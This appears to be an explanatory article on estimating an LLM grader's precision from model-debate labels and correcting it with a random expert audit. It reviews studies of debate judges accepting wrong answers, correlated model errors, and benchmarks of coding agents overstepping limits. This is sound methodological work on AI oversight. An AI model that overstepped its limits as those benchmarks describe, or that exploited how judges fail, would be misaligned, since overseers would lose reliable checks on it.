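# Estimating an automated grader's precision from its own debate labels, and correcting the estimate with an expert audit

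## Grading without expert labels: the terms and a worked example

An automated grader is a program that gives each item a yes or no verdict, for example "this answer is correct" or "this output breaks the rule". It is usually a large language model (LLM) working from a written prompt, often called an LLM judge. A grader's precision is the share of its yes verdicts that a qualified person would confirm. Measuring precision takes qualified people, and teams often build a grader because they have too few of them. Some teams instead have other models label the items, for instance by debating each one, and report how often the grader's yes verdicts match those labels. This match rate is usually higher than the grader's precision. Experts can correct it by labelling a sample of the items that the grader marked yes.

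### Why the expert labels are missing

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code, such as a string match or a unit test, is fast and cheap but tends to reject correct answers that take an unexpected form. A model can grade open-ended text, but its grades can vary between runs, and somebody has to calibrate it against human graders. The guide describes human judgment as the gold standard, but expensive and slow.

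The cost of a label depends on who provides it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a crowdworker's label cost about eight cents and an LLM's a tenth of a cent. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist, on tasks that can take several hours. At that rate, 10,000 labels would cost half a million dollars even if each took only six minutes. Experts can also be scarce. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tried LLMs on German law exams because there are too few qualified graders for the number of exams.

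So models often do most of the grading. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had LLM judges score coding agents' behaviour in 900 transcripts, and verified the judges by hand.

Experts also disagree with one another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, cites an exercise in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grade had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Treating an expert label as the truth is therefore a simplification, but the arithmetic below does so because precision has to be measured against a fixed reference.

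### Precision, recall and the base rate

In an invented collection of 10,000 items, experts would answer yes to 2,000 if asked about every item. Those 2,000 are the truly positive items, and their share of the collection, 20%, is the base rate.

A grader now goes through the collection and also marks 2,000 items positive. "Positive" on its own means only this, that the grader's verdict was yes. The two groups of 2,000 overlap without being the same:

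| | Expert yes | Expert no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader yes | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Grader no | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the grader's positives that experts would confirm. The top row shows 1,600 of 2,000, so precision is 80%. Recall is the share of all truly positive items that the grader marks positive. The first column shows that this is also 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. The two are equal only because the grader here marks as many items positive as there are truly positive ones.

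Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. A grader that marked a single, obvious item positive would have a precision of 100% and a recall close to zero. Precision also depends on the collection being graded. Foody (2023) explains in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that precision changes with the base rate, even when the grader is no better or worse on truly positive or truly negative items than before.

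### Agreement is a different quantity

Papers that validate a grader often report raw agreement instead, which is how often its verdicts match the human ones over all items, yes and no together. In the example, raw agreement is (1,600 + 7,600) / 10,000, or 92%. This is higher than the 80% precision mostly because it counts the 7,600 easy rejections. A useless grader that marked every item negative would agree with the experts 80% of the time.

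*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which most answers are right and a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate even though it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the usual repair. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes:

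kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the grader and the experts each answer yes to 20% of the items. By chance, they would both answer yes on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items and both answer no on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. The grader that marks everything negative has a kappa of zero.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two answers, with verdicts from human experts. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.51, agreed with the experts 85% of the time.

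Kappa is a better guide than raw agreement to whether a grader discriminates at all, but it doesn't measure precision. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, point out that kappa is symmetric, so swapping the grader's labels with the true labels doesn't change its value. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items therefore count equally, whereas precision depends only on the accepted items.

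A small human check in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the difference concrete. Two people labelled 60 answers that an LLM judge had already graded, and settled their disagreements. The judge had accepted 16 answers, all of them right, and rejected 44, of which 10 were right after all. Agreement was 83.3% and kappa 0.645, yet precision in the sample was 100%. Now suppose the ten errors had gone the other way, so that the judge accepted ten wrong answers and rejected no right ones. Agreement would still be 83.3% and kappa 0.645, but precision would be 16 out of 26, or 62%. (Sixteen correct positives are thin evidence in any case. A grader whose true precision was 83% would produce a clean run of 16 about one time in twenty.)

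Kappa can also fall to zero when positives are rare, even if the judges and the human annotators agree on nearly everything. This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. Some violations hardly ever occurred, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a handful of disagreements pushed kappa to zero or below. One judge's kappa ranged from 0.85 on one type of violation to −0.02 on another. When positives are this rare, a reader can infer little from a kappa near zero about how many of the flagged cases were real.

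*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compared published medical judges on agreement, kappa and correlation, the three measures that were widely reported. Readers who want a grader's precision, the share of its positives that are right, often have to calculate it from the cell counts, if the paper prints them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) prints them for a judge of legal answers. That judge's agreement was 88.3%, but its precision was about 98.6%, because almost all its errors came from being too strict.

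### The same grader against debate labels

Everything so far assumed expert labels. A team without them can use pseudo-labels, which models produce as substitutes for an expert's labels. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025), for instance, uses an LLM to label news items as real, fake or uncertain. A debate label is a pseudo-label produced by having models argue over an item before one or more of them decides on a verdict.

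Developers already use debate this way. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) generated training examples for guardrails, which are small classifiers that check a model's output against a company's policy. They used debate instead of human annotators to verify each example's label. Training on those examples raised one small model's accuracy from 52% to 96% on a rule about repeated customer messages. Mazza and Levi could measure this gain because they had human-labelled test sets of 112 to 200 items for each task. The team in the invented example has no such set, so it can measure its grader only against the debate's labels.

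The share of the grader's positives that the pseudo-labels confirm is the pseudo-precision. Debate labels confirm 1,880 of the grader's 2,000 positives, so pseudo-precision is 94%. With the expert verdicts added, which the team cannot see, the 2,000 positives divide as follows:

| The grader's 2,000 positives | Expert yes | Expert no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate yes | 1,560 | 320 | 1,880 |
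| Debate no | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |

The grader and the debate both accept the 320 items in the top row that experts would reject. These are shared false positives. The team sees only the right-hand column.

The 14-point difference in this example is invented, but models and experts do differ by about this much. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four LLM judges and two independent clinicians decided whether 50 chatbot replies showed proper caution when a patient's message lacked key details. The judges passed between 66% and 84% of the replies, while one clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. How lenient the judges look therefore depends a good deal on which clinician they are compared with.

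### Who is misled by 94%

Someone filtering training data keeps only the 2,000 positives. At an estimated precision of 94%, they expect 120 bad examples in the set, but they get 400. The same thing happens when the grader's score is itself the training signal, as in OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning for developers, where one model grades the outputs of the model being trained. This is probably the worst of the cases, since nobody needs to look at individual items again and the error may never be found.

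Suppose a benchmark publisher uses the grader to decide which of a model's answers are correct. The published score of 20% would happen to be correct, because the 400 wrong answers that the grader accepted exactly offset the 400 right ones that it missed. If the grader keeps the same error rates, accepting 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a weaker model that gets 10% right will score 12.5%, and a stronger one that gets 40% right will score 35%. The measured gap between them will be 22.5 points instead of 30. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the general pattern in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. An imperfect judge overestimates weak models and underestimates strong ones, with a crossover point that depends on its two error rates. A publisher who believes the 94% precision estimate will put the number of wrongly credited answers at 120 rather than 400,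 and may see little reason to correct the scores.

Reviewers who receive the flagged cases will discover the error, because they were told to expect about one false alarm in 17 and will find one in five. By then, someone has already set staffing for the lower rate, and if a flag has consequences for the person behind it, 400 people have been wrongly flagged instead of the expected 120. Precision can be much lower in practice. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a human reviewer checked flagged conversation turns without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. In one category of flagged words, 16.4% were genuine, compared with 88.9% of flagged apologies. The samples were small and the intervals wide (roughly 9 to 28% and 67 to 97%), but the intervals don't overlap.

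### From debate labels to a corrected figure

A team that starts with no expert labels can still arrive at a defensible precision figure if it brings experts in once, late, and on the right items. Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time. In order, they are:

1. Label. Models debate each item, and the team takes the verdicts as labels.
2. Tune. The team adjusts the grader's prompt, threshold or weights until its verdicts match the debate labels well.
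3. Measure. The team computes pseudo-precision, 94% in the example.
4. Audit. Experts label a sample of the grader's positives, which the team draws at random with known probabilities.
5. Correct. The team replaces the 94% with audited precision, an estimate from the audit in which each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that an item with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten.

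## How debate produces labels, and which errors remain

Debate labelling takes two main forms. In a judged debate, models argue about an answer and a judge decides whether it is right. In a panel debate, several models answer independently, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for a limited judge to supervise systems more capable than itself. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that it helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters could quote. Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain that same year when the judge could see everything. A team that labels its own items normally shows the judge everything, so Kenton and colleagues' result is more relevant.

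### One item, from answer to verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a simple version of the judged form. A proposer model writes an answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it. Both then speak for two rounds, and neither may change sides. A weaker model reads the task, the answer and the speeches, and decides whether the answer is correct. It matters that the critic can agree, because otherwise it would have to invent faults in correct answers.

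One of their items is a programming problem about trees, structures in which nodes branch off below a single root. The size of a node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it. Given a number of nodes n and a total s, the program has to decide whether the subtree sizes of some n-node tree add up to s, and build such a tree if one exists. The debate went as follows:

1. The proposer wrote a program that rejects s as too small only when it is below n. This check is too lenient, since the smallest possible total is 2n − 1.
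2. The critic objected that the true minimum comes from a star, in which every other node hangs directly from the root.
3. The judge worked out the minimum again and tried a case that neither debater had run, n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, but the program claims to have built one.
4. The judge ruled the program incorrect, and the item's label is "no".

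The label was right, because the program passed only 4 of 10 hidden tests. Without a critic, the same judge had accepted the program after it re-ran the three examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and marked all four as passed.

Rebuttals made little difference to the verdicts. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94 to 99% of items. For labelling, a team can probably stop after an answer, one critique and a verdict.

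### From verdicts to labels

A single judge's verdict is used as the label. If several models give verdicts, the team needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule affects which errors end up in the labels.

Majority vote is the most common rule. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five agents judged each candidate answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently argued, and the system accepted an answer only if at least three judged it supported. An undecided agent therefore counted against acceptance, which protects precision but lowers recall somewhat.

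In Mazza and Levi's system, an advocate defends the label intended for each generated example, and the system keeps the example only if every judge agrees. In one case about repeated customer messages, two judges disagreed in the first round, then both changed their minds, so they still disagreed in the second. The generator then rewrote the example to meet the objection. The system would have dropped the example if the rewrites had kept failing. This works for synthetic examples, but a team grading real items can't rewrite the ones its judges disagree on.

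Another option is to send cases to people when the debaters still disagree. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, labelled whether a passage helps to answer a search query. Two copies of one model began with opposite positions and argued for up to two rounds. If they came to agree, their verdict became the label. The 3.5% of cases on which they still disagreed went to human annotators, along with the arguments.

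A team can also keep only the verdicts the judge is confident in. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried this with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Accuracy was 61.3% over all judgments and 75.0% over those with confidence of at least 85, but only 27.6% of judgments met that cut-off.

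If the team discards or diverts the split cases, its pseudo-precision covers only the positives on which the models agreed, which are probably the easier ones. The invented example avoids this problem by assuming that the debate reaches a verdict on all 2,000.

### Accuracy against known answers

The largest gain in precision comes from a side experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They used 58 hard competition problems in combinatorics, number theory and algebra, each with one correct candidate answer and two or three wrong ones, for a total of 195 answers, 137 of them wrong. A single GPT-5.2 judge at low reasoning effort assessed every answer, and so did a panel of five copies of the same model, each with its own job, such as checking boundary cases or solving the problem independently. The panel debated for up to five rounds, and each round required every agent to answer an opposing claim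 and carry out a new check.

| Mean of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 58) | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 52% | 64% |

Debate removed nearly nine in ten of the single judge's false positives and accepted more of the right answers, but it used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole system, including the extra checking. They did not test 25 independent judgments, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the arguing itself. The sample is also small. With about 40 acceptances per run, a 95% interval around a precision of 92.5% runs from roughly 80% to 97%.

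Ban and colleagues compared their labels with experts' labels on 700 pairs of query and passage. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on relevant and irrelevant passages, was 95.2% for debate and 73.9% for a single judge. Three crowdworkers voting on each case reached 93.8%. The debate figure leaves out the 3.5% of cases that went to people, but this explains little of the gap between debate and the single judge, because a method that used one model's confidence to send the same share of cases to people reached only 82.1%.

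Even so, a debate with 95.2% balanced accuracy can produce "yes" labels with lower precision. Suppose it correctly labels 95.2% of the truly positive items and 95.2% of the truly negative ones in the invented collection, where the base rate is 20%. It will accept 1,904 of the 2,000 true positives and 384 of the 8,000 true negatives, so the precision of its "yes" labels will be 83%.

Elasky and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Hidden tests or a hidden solution determined which answers were correct. Their baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

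| Debaters and judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False positives, consultancy | False positives, debate | False positives as a share of debate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% | 96% |
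| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 67% |

The false positives in the third and fourth columns are percentages of all verdicts. Debate helped on three of the five pairings, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. The two small changes at the bottom are within noise.

The precision of the debate labels can be calculated from the published counts. The Opus proposer was right on 60.5% of the puzzles. The judge wrongly rejected 0.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 18.5%, so the answers it rightly accepted were 59.7% of the total. Its precision was therefore 59.7 / (59.7 + 18.5), or 76%, up from about 68% under consultancy. The same calculation gives about 88% for the Gemini pairing and 89% for the larger Qwen one. A team that treated any of these verdicts as the truth would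 be relying on labels in which at least one accepted answer in ten was wrong.

The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better alone while debate scores barely changed. When they also used a simpler prompt, the advantage shrank to 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A team that already uses a strong judge can expect a smaller gain from adding a critic than these headline figures suggest.

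### The false positives that survive

Debate reduces false positives, in which the judge accepts a wrong answer, but they still make up most of the judge's errors. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings in four formats, and false positives made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations. Only ten of the 20 included a critic, and false positives reached 70% in eight of those ten. In the Gemini pairing, every error that remained after debate was a false positive.

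They then had Claude Opus classify the reasoning in the transcripts. No human checked its classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern was strong. In 89 to 100% of the false positives on logic puzzles, the judge had adopted the proposer's account of the rule and tested the answer only within that account. Critics endorsed a wrong answer on 7 to 20% of all items, and in most of the cases reviewed they had also accepted the proposer's framing. On code, the two weaker judges mostly repeated claims from the transcript and treated this as checking them.

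The wrong answers that survive a debate therefore tend to be those with an explanation good enough to get past both a critic and a judge, so they are not a random sample of wrong answers. A grader built on a similar model may well accept them too.

Some errors survive even though the critic finds them. In one item from the gpt-oss pairing, the program gave the right output for every n from 1 upwards and the wrong one for n = 0. The critic named this case in its final speech. The judge responded with a table whose row for n = 0 described a special case that the program did not contain. It accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99, so a confidence cut-off would have kept this label.

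Debates also reject correct answers. On another programming problem, the proposer and the critic both described a correct program accurately, but the judge ruled it incorrect because of a bug that the program already guarded against. In the invented example, the 40 items that experts accept and the debate rejects represent errors of this kind.

Apparent false positives can also arise when the written task doesn't match the ground truth. Elasky and colleagues had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the judge's false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% without it. They traced most of this to the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the hidden test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge agreed, and both programs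 failed the test. The same could happen to a team whose written rule differs from the rule its experts apply. The debaters would argue from the written rule, and an expert would later mark some of the resulting labels wrong.

### Judges that debate does not help

Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement, another copy defended a false one, and the judge had to choose between the two statements. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate.

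Model judges gained much less consistently. Among those given no special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The leading models were still far more accurate than the humans after the debate, so these results aren't a reason to replace model judges with lay people. The models probably gained less because they already knew many of the facts and had little to learn from the arguments, as Carro and colleagues suggest. The format may also have mattered, because one capable debater always had to defend a falsehood, whereas the critic in the programming experiments could agree with a correct answer.

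Debate can also reinforce a judge's existing error. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the general topic, it chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Under the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The effect evidently varies considerably between models, so one team's results may not carry over to another team's judge.

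Discussion within a panel can lead a correct majority to a wrong answer. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three copies of one model answered multiple-choice questions independently, discussed them for three rounds and took a majority vote, with no separate judge. In 6,925 debates, most of them between small open models, a correct majority became a wrong one 253 times.

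Debate still improved accuracy overall. In a further analysis of 6,525 debates between open models, 804 wrong majorities became right and 251 right ones became wrong, a net gain of 8.5 points. But the losses differed sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.15% of its correct majorities, Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.46%, and one Qwen model lost almost half. A GLM-4.6 panel's accuracy on 200 questions barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the panel had lost six right answers and gained five.

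Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore hide disagreement at the start. Across nine models in Li and colleagues' data, disagreement among the initial answers was a good predictor that a correct majority would collapse, with an area under the curve of 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Early disagreement can also come before a correction, so it isn't a reason to cancel the debate. But the initial votes are worth saving with the final label, since the debate has already produced them.

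### Conditions that predict better labels

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the answer. It did not help in the two where critic and judge were about equally good. A more obvious predictor, whether the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict where debate helped, because it was true of all five pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, since a judge can't learn much from a critic that is no better informed.

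The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Where debate helped, the judge had done its own checking in 91 to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. For the gpt-oss judge, that share was 82% under consultancy but only 31% once a critic joined, apparently because it summarised the dispute instead of testing the claims.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a shorter account of the same experiments, recommends measuring both conditions before relying on debate. Comparing the critic with the judge requires a small set of items with known answers, which the team in the invented example doesn't have. Reading transcripts to see whether the judge ran a test of its own requires no labels, so any team can do that.

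The case for mixing model families is weaker. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven model judges discuss a debate after reading it. Panels that mixed five models from three developers improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of Claude Sonnet 4 alone fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the single-model panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, and in the mixed panels the reverse was true. But the mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models. Cheng and colleagues and Ban and colleagues both got their large gains from copies of a single model with different instructions. Different roles or opposing starting positions may provide some of the benefit that people expect from different models, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

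## Why agreement with debate labels overstates precision

Pseudo-precision and precision are both shares of the same 2,000 positives, so any difference between them must come from items on which the debate and the experts disagree. Shared false positives push pseudo-precision up, and items that the debate wrongly rejects push it down. Undoing both effects gives an identity:

precision = pseudo-precision − shared false positives + wrongly rejected items

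Every term is a share of the grader's positives. In the invented example, the 320 shared false positives make up 16% of the grader's 2,000 positives and the 40 wrongly rejected items make up 2%, so precision is 94 − 16 + 2 = 80%. Pseudo-precision is too high exactly when shared false positives outnumber wrongly rejected items.

A high pseudo-precision can overstate precision by much more than it can understate it. The debate rejected only 120 of the grader's 2,000 positives, so even if it was wrong about all of them, 94% would be just 6 points too low. It accepted the other 1,880, and we can't tell from the 94% how many of those are wrong.

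### When the figure comes out too low

Agreement with debate labels can also understate precision. Suppose the debate accepted 90% of the grader's 1,600 true positives and 20% of its 400 false positives. It would confirm 1,440 + 80 = 1,520 of the 2,000 items, a pseudo-precision of 76%. Subtracting the shared false positives (4% of the total) and adding back the wrongly rejected true positives (8%) again gives the true precision of 80%.

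A debate could produce these rates by accepting 90% of all truly positive items in the collection and 20% of all truly negative ones, regardless of the grader's verdict. The two verdicts would then be conditionally independent, meaning that among items with the same true label, knowing the grader's verdict doesn't help predict the debate's. Under conditional dependence it does help, typically because the grader and the debate tend to make mistakes on the same items.

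The table below shows how much this difference matters. In both columns, the debate accepts 1,800 of the 2,000 truly positive items and 1,600 of the 8,000 truly negative ones, so its overall error rates are the same. The columns differ only in how much the debate's errors overlap with the grader's.

| Items that the debate accepts | Independent errors | Dependent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's true positives (of 1,600) | 1,440 | 1,560 |
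| Grader's false positives (of 400) | 80 | 320 |
| True positives that the grader missed (of 400) | 360 | 240 |
| Other truly negative items (of 7,600) | 1,520 | 1,280 |
| Pseudo-precision | 76% | 94% |

The right-hand column gives the same 94% as the running example. A team that tested its debate on items with known answers would find the same accuracy in both cases, so it couldn't tell from that test whether pseudo-precision is too high or too low. For that, it would have to know how the debate performs on the grader's own positives.

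Independence doesn't guarantee an estimate that is too low, either. If the grader's precision is p, and the debate accepts a share s of its true positives and a share f of its false ones, then

pseudo-precision = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With s at 90% and f at 20%, a grader with 50% precision would get an estimate of 55%. At these rates, the estimate is too high when precision is below 67% and too low when it is above. With the rates in the running example (s at 97.5% and f at 80%), that threshold rises to 97%, so the estimate would be too high for almost any grader.

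Real LLM judges have rates much closer to the second pair. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had already marked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. The six models' true precision ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%. By the equation above, which Jain and colleagues also use, a judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback would put the worst model's precision at 93% and the best model's at 95%, hiding most of the real difference between them.

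These were single judges, and a debate would probably accept fewer of the invalid items.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. Foody shows with simulations that the resulting accuracy figures can be too high or too low, depending on how common the condition is and what kind of errors the older test makes.

Typhoid testing is an example. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, reviewed 139 papers and found that most used blood culture as the reference. Blood culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses about half of all cases. To show how this affects results, they constructed a hypothetical case in which 20% of patients have typhoid, and a new test detects 80% of those patients and correctly clears 90% of the others. Comparing the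 new test with blood culture gives the correct sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 80% if the two err independently, but 96% if they tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

Storey and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients that a test clears), from which precision can be calculated. The new test's true precision is 67%. Blood culture has no false positives for the new test to share, so using it as the reference can only make precision look worse. Measured against blood culture, the new test's precision appears to be 33% with independent errors and 40% with the correlated ones.

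Their second reference is a hypothetical test that is right for 85% of the sick and 85% of the healthy. This is closer to a debate, because it can make both kinds of error. The apparent precision of the new test now depends heavily on the correlation between the two tests among patients with the same true condition:

| Correlation | Shared false positives | Wrongly rejected | Apparent precision (true value 67%) |
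|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 5% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 2% | 95% |

Neither test became more accurate between the first row and the last. Storey and colleagues think full independence is unlikely in practice, since typhoid tests tend to detect related biological markers or use related methods.

The distortion is sometimes smaller. *MetaBayesDTA*, a paper on software for combining studies of medical tests, analyzes real data on a dementia questionnaire. Treating the reference diagnosis as perfect overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity by about 2 points and understated its specificity by about 5. Statistical corrections exist, but those compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* all performed poorly when the two tests' errors were correlated.

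### Why the grader and the debaters make the same mistakes

A team usually builds its grader and its debate from what it already has, so both often use the same model, or two models with similar training, and work from the same written rule and the same text. Each of these similarities can lead the grader and the debate to make the same errors.

The simplest case is when one model fills both roles. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students asked a model each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so the rate would be lower for a current one. But a model that reliably makes a particular mistake may well repeat it when consulted in another role.

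Newer models show the same pattern and share some of these errors with each other. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) took 200 questions from each of four sets of financial questions and altered them in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options. They then tested how consistently GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered. Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

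Consistency was still informative, since about 6% of the high-consistency results were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Most of the errors fell in the high-consistency group because nearly 90% of all results did. A team that kept only the consistent answers would cut its error rate by about a third but retain most of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two models on 4,264 items that both had answered. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of them, while independent errors would have produced about 45. These items include several versions of the same questions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if every question were different. Some of the overlap may also arise because certain questions are hard for any model. That would not make the precision estimate more accurate, because an item that is hard for every model can become a shared false positive just as easily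 as one that exposes a flaw in a particular model.

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers older models. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the answers of 71 models to another 14,042, and ratings of job applicants by 20 models. In the set with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In the set with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

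Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked the other models against its answers. This is very close to measuring pseudo-precision, because each answer amounts to a claim to be right and the judge's answer serves as the label. The method consistently inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, most of all those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

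The inflation that Kim and colleagues found implies that the models often failed on the same questions, besides choosing the same wrong answers. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a model on 70%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 6% of questions. Even if they chose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the model would gain only 3.6 points for wrong answers that matched the judge's and lose 14 points for right answers that didn't, so its score would be too low. At the same 60% match rate, the score would be too high only if both were wrong on more than 12.5% of questions, over twice the rate expected by chance.

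Ability probably explains part of this, since models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how a judge's ability affects its verdicts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as right or wrong, and the financial professionals marked the answers to their own questions. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it graded one answer at a time.

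| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly, no reference | Questions it had got wrong, no reference | Questions it had got wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that they couldn't answer themselves, the judges did little better than chance until they were given a reference answer, which improved their results sharply. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.14 either way, so Yi's drop from 0.23 to 0.18 could easily be noise. Kappa alone doesn't show whether the judges erred towards acceptance, but Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

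Having the judge work out its own answer first didn't solve the problem. In a second task, where judges picked the right answer from a pair, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it had answered incorrectly was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. A debate has the same weakness when the critic endorses the proposer's wrong answer.

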